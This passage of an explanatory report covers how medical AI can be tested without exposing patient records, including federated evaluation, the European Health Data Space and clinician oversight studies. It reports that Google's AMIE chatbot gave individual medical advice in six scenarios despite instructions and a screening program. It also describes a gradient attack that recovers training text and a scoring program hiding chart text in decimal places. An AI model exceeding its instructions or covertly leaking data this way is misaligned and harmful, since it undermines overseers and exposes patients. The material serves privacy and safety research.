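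In the FeTS results, Zenk and colleagues identified several kinds of failure, such as mistaking signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, or missing a small bright spot away from the main tumour. They found these by looking at badly scored cases in the part of the test set that they held centrally. They also had scores for individual patients at the other sites, but they explain that finding the source of a failure requires images, predictions or other details, which privacy concerns often make unavailable.

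A clinician at the hospital could read the cases where the model failed, work out what they had in common, and write a fictional case with the same features. If the model also failed on the fictional case, an engineer could rerun it without seeing a real patient's chart.

### Grading free-text answers

FeTS could score all 41 models automatically against one set of correct outlines that experts had already drawn. Chatbots and scribes are harder to test this way, because two good summaries of the same chart may share few sentences, and a fluent summary may leave out an important allergy.

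The model's answers tend to repeat details from the chart, so a hospital that sent them to a central team for grading would be sending out patient information. The graders would also need the chart itself to spot omissions. The grading therefore has to happen inside the hospital.

Checking the answers takes clinicians a lot of time. If each answer takes five minutes, the 2,050 cases in the example above would take about 171 hours for one model and 7,000 hours for 41 models. Clinicians at different hospitals may also apply different standards. If those at Hospital C are stricter, some of its 20% error rate is due to the stricter grading and not the model. The organisers could check for this by having every hospital grade the same few dozen answers about invented patients.

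An AI grader could do most of the grading if it ran on each hospital's own computers. Each hospital would first have to compare the AI's grades with those of local clinicians, because a grader that misses the kinds of error the tested model makes would make that model look safer than it is.

### Leakage in federated training

Federated evaluation is different from federated training, in which hospitals improve a shared model without pooling their records. In federated training, each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Those changes can reveal much more about the data than an evaluation score does.

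In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker who controlled the server could recover. They simulated six hospitals training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. The attack relied on gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each part of a model to reduce its error.

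The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Suppose one of those numbers is *x*, and a part of the model calculates *wx* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are values that training adjusts. If *g* is how strongly the result affects the model's error, then

- gradient for *w* = *g* × *x*
- gradient for *b* = *g*

Dividing the first by the second gives *x*. If the server receives 0.6 and 2, it can calculate that *x* was 0.3. It can recover the other numbers in the same way and look up the word they represent.

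Ordinary training adds together the gradients from many words, which makes the individual words harder to recover. The attacker secretly added a small module to the model before sending it to the hospitals. The module had 1,000 parts that separated the words again. The server recovered 31% to 44% of sentences exactly, depending on the data and settings. Training on more text at once reduced the leakage but didn't stop it. Splitting the text with a vocabulary made for radiology exposed more clinical terms than using either of two general vocabularies.

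This was close to a worst case, because the attacker controlled the server and the hospitals used no defences. The hospitals could have noticed the extra module, which made the model about 1.4% larger, or hidden their individual updates from the server. Parampottupadam and colleagues therefore present the figures as an upper limit on what this attack would recover from undefended systems, and expect much less leakage where hospitals use common safeguards.

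The attack doesn't apply directly to evaluation, because a hospital that only tests a model has no gradients to send. Karargyris and colleagues note that scores contain far less information than training updates. The hospital can also run the test offline, so it can see exactly what it is about to send.

A malicious scoring program could still leak patient data by hiding text in the later decimal places of its results. A score with 15 decimal places has room for about six characters, so scores for 1,000 patients could carry roughly 1,000 words copied from their charts. Rounding each score to two places would remove most of that space.

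Accurately reported scores can also reveal a little about patients. If a hospital reports 10 errors in 50 cases, then adds one patient and reports 11 in 51, anyone who knows who was added can tell that the model got that patient's case wrong. The hospital could add patients in larger groups or use differential privacy to add random noise to the totals.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, would let testers see much more. It permits the training and testing of algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems. The work must count as scientific research, contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients or health professionals. Both companies and universities can apply.

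A tester will apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. The tester must explain the purpose, the records needed, who will see them and what computing tools the work requires, and must also show a lawful basis under the GDPR. By default the tester will get anonymised data. If the test can't work with that, the access body can provide pseudonymised records, which have codes in place of names.

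If the access body approves, it issues a permit and requires hospitals to supply the records. A hospital that deliberately withholds data or misses the deadline can be fined for each day of delay. In MedPerf, by contrast, any hospital can decline to take part.

The tester then works in a secure processing environment, a computer system that only the people named in the permit can enter and that logs what they do. They can't give anyone else access, so a model that runs only on its developer's servers would be hard to test unless the developer installed a copy inside.

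Testers may take out only non-personal data, such as an error rate, and the access body checks each download. Failures involving rare diseases may be the hardest to describe outside, since the regulation's preamble warns that even anonymised data can identify people with such diseases. A developer who retrained a model inside would presumably also have to show that it hadn't memorised anyone's records.

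Testers must also publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing, so a company couldn't simply withhold a bad result, although the access body can allow more time. Testers must tell the access body about any significant finding concerning a patient's health. If a test revealed a tumour that the hospital had missed, the hospital could then inform the patient.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that the access body has already issued, and member states may allow some public bodies to override it for important purposes. If people with stigmatised conditions opt out more often than others, tests will include too few of them.

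The rules take effect in stages. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) gives 25 March 2025 as the date the regulation entered into force and lists four later dates of application:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation starts to apply in general, and member states must have named their access bodies |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most data, including electronic health records |
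| 26 March 2031 | Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other types become available |
| 26 March 2035 | A remaining provision on the cross-border network applies |

From 2029, testers will be able to look for suitable data in national catalogues and in a central catalogue at European level, according to SPMS (2025), an agency of Portugal's health ministry.

### Which method takes more legal work

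A tester who wants records from several EU countries will be able to submit a single application, and the access bodies will forward it to each other. Each country will still make its own decision, although one may recognise another's permit. With MedPerf, the organisers must reach a separate agreement with every hospital.

The European route may still be slow. An access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the hospital has three months to supply the data, and the access body normally has another two to make the data available. That adds up to eight months, or 14 if the access body uses both of the three-month extensions. If a vendor updates its model every few months, the tested version could be out of date before the results appear. The access body can also charge fees.

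| | Federated evaluation with MedPerf | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the test | Each hospital | The access body in each country |
| Can a hospital refuse? | Yes | Generally not, once there is a permit |
| Can testers read the errors? | Usually not | Yes, if the permit names them |
| What leaves | Scores the hospital has approved | Anonymous results the access body has checked |
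| Available | Now | From March 2029 for most data |

A permit can last up to ten years, and testers can apply to extend it once by up to ten more. A team could therefore keep its failure cases inside the environment and rerun them on new versions of a model. The data must be deleted within six months after the permit expires, but the access body can keep the instructions for rebuilding the dataset.

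The regulation also lets applicants request only statistics. The access body does the analysis, and the applicant never sees the records. This resembles federated evaluation and would have the same weakness for a red team. It isn't clear that an access body would have to run an applicant's AI model to produce the statistics.

Developers could combine the two methods by using federated evaluation to find the hospitals where a model does badly, then applying for permission to read those hospitals' records. In the earlier example, they would need to read the records of 50 patients at Hospital C instead of all 2,050, which would make the request easier to justify.

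## Clinician oversight of models in live care

In clinician-in-the-loop oversight, a clinician reviews a model's output before or while it affects care. This has a legal advantage over outside testing because the doctor treating a patient already has permission to read the chart. Her review tests the model on a real patient without showing the record to anyone new. In the United States this counts as treatment, so HIPAA's minimum necessary rule doesn't limit what she may read. Her review requires no waiver, data use agreement or permit, though the hospital still needs a suitable contract to send the chart to an outside company's model. The arrangement protects patients only if clinicians notice the model's errors, and the evidence that they do is not very reassuring.

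### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's AI Consult software sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o to be checked and shows them the model's comments. The clinical officers decide whether to follow its advice.

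When Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Since January 2025 it has run automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

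Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested the automatic version in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the team knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

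A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The paper reports how much each type of error fell from March onwards and how many visits it took to prevent one. Together, these figures imply the following error rates:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
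| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

The tool helped, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had the tool. The exact rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the panel.

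Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Clinicians also needed persuading to act on the alerts. At first, those who could see the alerts ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as those who couldn't. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

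Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. The software's advice had not created a new danger in any of them, but two patients had died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have access to the software. It had raised several red alerts in the background that nobody treating the patient could see. The other was an infant for whom the software had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw that alert.

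### The consent behind the review

The clinicians needed no new access to patient data to use AI Consult, but the physicians who rated the visits did, because they were not treating the patients. Korom and colleagues therefore included only patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on data without identifiers and follow-up calls. This excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits. Patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study, but none did. A Kenyan ethics committee decided that the study needed no separate consent because it used routine data and didn't change the care that patients would otherwise have received.

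Penda trains clinicians not to type identifiers into their notes. Its data team checked the study's notes, found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000, and removed them. The researchers saw only the cleaned data. They followed Kenya's Data Protection Act and plan to destroy the data five years after publication, so the failures may no longer be available to rerun on much later models.

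### How often clinicians rejected harmful advice

The error rates above show how well the software caught clinicians' mistakes. The best evidence from Penda on how well clinicians caught the software's mistakes concerns the older version with the button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that the model had recommended something potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians ignored this advice in 48 cases (42%), followed part of it in 42 and followed all of it in 25, so it influenced the final record in 67 visits, or 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

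Clinicians acted on 22% of the advice that could have made a risky plan safer, compared with 58% of the harmful advice.

The 42% catch rate is rough because it depends on reviewers' judgement after the event. One reviewer contributed ten of the 37 most serious ratings. In many of those 37 cases, the model endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, and clinicians have little reason to question software that agrees with them.

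Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

A later randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how the automatic version affected patients' health. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After the team adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool,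 but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was judged safe, clinicians probably erred more often by following too little of it than by following too much.

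Patients in this trial gave written consent before the consultation and were told that AI might assist the clinician. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined, although people who didn't want follow-up calls were already ineligible. The system removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before GPT-4o processed the notes.

### Physicians supervising a diagnostic conversation

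Google has studied physician oversight of AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, under instructions to collect information without giving individual medical advice. AMIE then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient, and an experienced physician later edited both and decided whether to send the message. One group of early-career physicians and another of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE under the same rules.

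AMIE did better than both groups on most measures. An automated grader marked its first-choice diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

But the reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The unfamiliar way of working may partly explain this, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities. AMIE also gave individual medical advice in six scenarios, although it was instructed not to and a second program screened its replies. A physician who reads the transcript afterwards can't keep such advice from reaching the patient.

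In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a physician watched every conversation live. The study involved 100 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. They chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was:

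- an immediate risk that someone would come to harm
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation with AMIE, but by the rule of three, up to about 3% of similar conversations might need to be stopped. The study also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and patients known to be pregnant. AMIE may have made mistakes that did not lead to a stop, since supervisors had instructions to correct any errors with the patient after the chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but the patients' own clinicians wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans.

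This kind of oversight involved new access to patients' information, because the supervisor was never the clinician who would treat the patient, and the researchers read each patient's chart eight weeks later to find the final diagnosis. Patients gave written consent and signed a HIPAA authorisation. The arrangement would be expensive in ordinary care because it takes a physician's time for every conversation.

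*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) sets out Google's plan for a larger test comparing AI with standard practice among consenting patients of Included Health, an American provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

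In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic diseases. The trial covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system can't start a treatment or change a dose, and it must refer patients with warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe side effects to a clinician.

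Physicians check less as the trial goes on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before the system completes them. Clinicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then only a random sample each month. (Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prior reviews for each class of medicine, which would be much more thorough.)

In early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. That doesn't prove the renewals were unsafe, but at the same rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 renewals that a physician would have wanted to delay. Once physicians review cases only afterwards,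 some of those patients might already have the medicine by the time of the review.

The early reviews are also too few to rule out rare dangers. An error that occurs once in 1,000 requests has a 22% chance of appearing at least once in the first 250 and a 71% chance in the first 1,250. The physicians could overlook it even if it appeared.

The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah said the trial had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

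### Automation bias

People often accept an automated system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

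| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured trust in a supposed AI product, not the safety of a real one, and radiologists might behave differently with real patients.

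*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its level without AI. It also reports that people defer to software more when its answer is hard to check, and that showing them the software's reasons doesn't reliably help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found signs of overreliance when physicians received suggestions during a consultation.

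Clinicians were missing computer errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, which implies they caught about three quarters of these errors, so catch rates evidently vary a lot with the task.

Clinicians can also trust a model too little. The randomised copilot study cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

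### How many errors remain

If a model makes errors at rate *e* and clinicians catch a share *c* of them, the error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time. If clinicians catch 80% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. If they catch 40%, close to the figure from Penda's older version, it is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. In a hospital where clinicians ask 10,000 questions a day, the model would make 200 errors a day. Clinicians would miss 40 of them in the first case and 120 in the second.

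A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make care safer. If the model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but clinicians come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors instead of 80%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

Clinicians can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do this at rate *w*, the total becomes

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If the model errs in 2% of cases, clinicians catch 80% of those errors and *w* is just 1%, the total error rate is 0.4% + 0.98%, or about 1.4%. Clinicians would then introduce most of the remaining errors. The edits that worsened AMIE's diagnoses suggest this is a realistic concern.

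The catch rate also depends on what information the clinician has that the model lacks. In the linezolid example, the nurse caught the error because she knew about a drug that was no longer on the patient's medication list.

### When a correction improves the model

If the nurse only tells the doctor, her correction protects one patient, and the assistant will make the same mistake with the next patient who has recently stopped fluoxetine. To fix the assistant, someone has to record the model's input and output, what the clinician did and why. The people who maintain the model also need permission to see that record.

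Penda's clinical leaders could see the model's input, its alert and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They used clinicians' feedback to stop the software from requesting tests that the clinics didn't offer. Clinicians could also rate each response, but they rated only 12.5% of about 155,000.

A rejected alert is hard to interpret unless the clinician gives a reason. They may have spotted an error, misunderstood the advice or been in a hurry. Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes are similarly hard to interpret. Since the trial's panel considered most responses to red alerts unjustified, a developer who treated every rejection as proof of a bad alert could make the model worse.

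Sharing the record is subject to legal limits that didn't apply to the bedside check, including those in the vendor's contract with the hospital. A formal report of harm may reach more people, but it usually won't cover an error that a clinician caught in time. In Utah, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report that includes physicians' decisions on renewals, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. The state can use the report to supervise the trial, but other developers can't learn from it unless the state shares the details.

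The Kenyan trial's team goes further and plans to release de-identified notes, the model's advice and experts' ratings for 2,000 visits within 12 months of publication, though not the full records. Other researchers could then run a newer model on the same notes. Penda and its software supplier also offer outsiders a demonstration copy of the whole system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A red team could enter invented patients and see which dangerous plans fail to trigger a red alert, without reading any real patient's chart.
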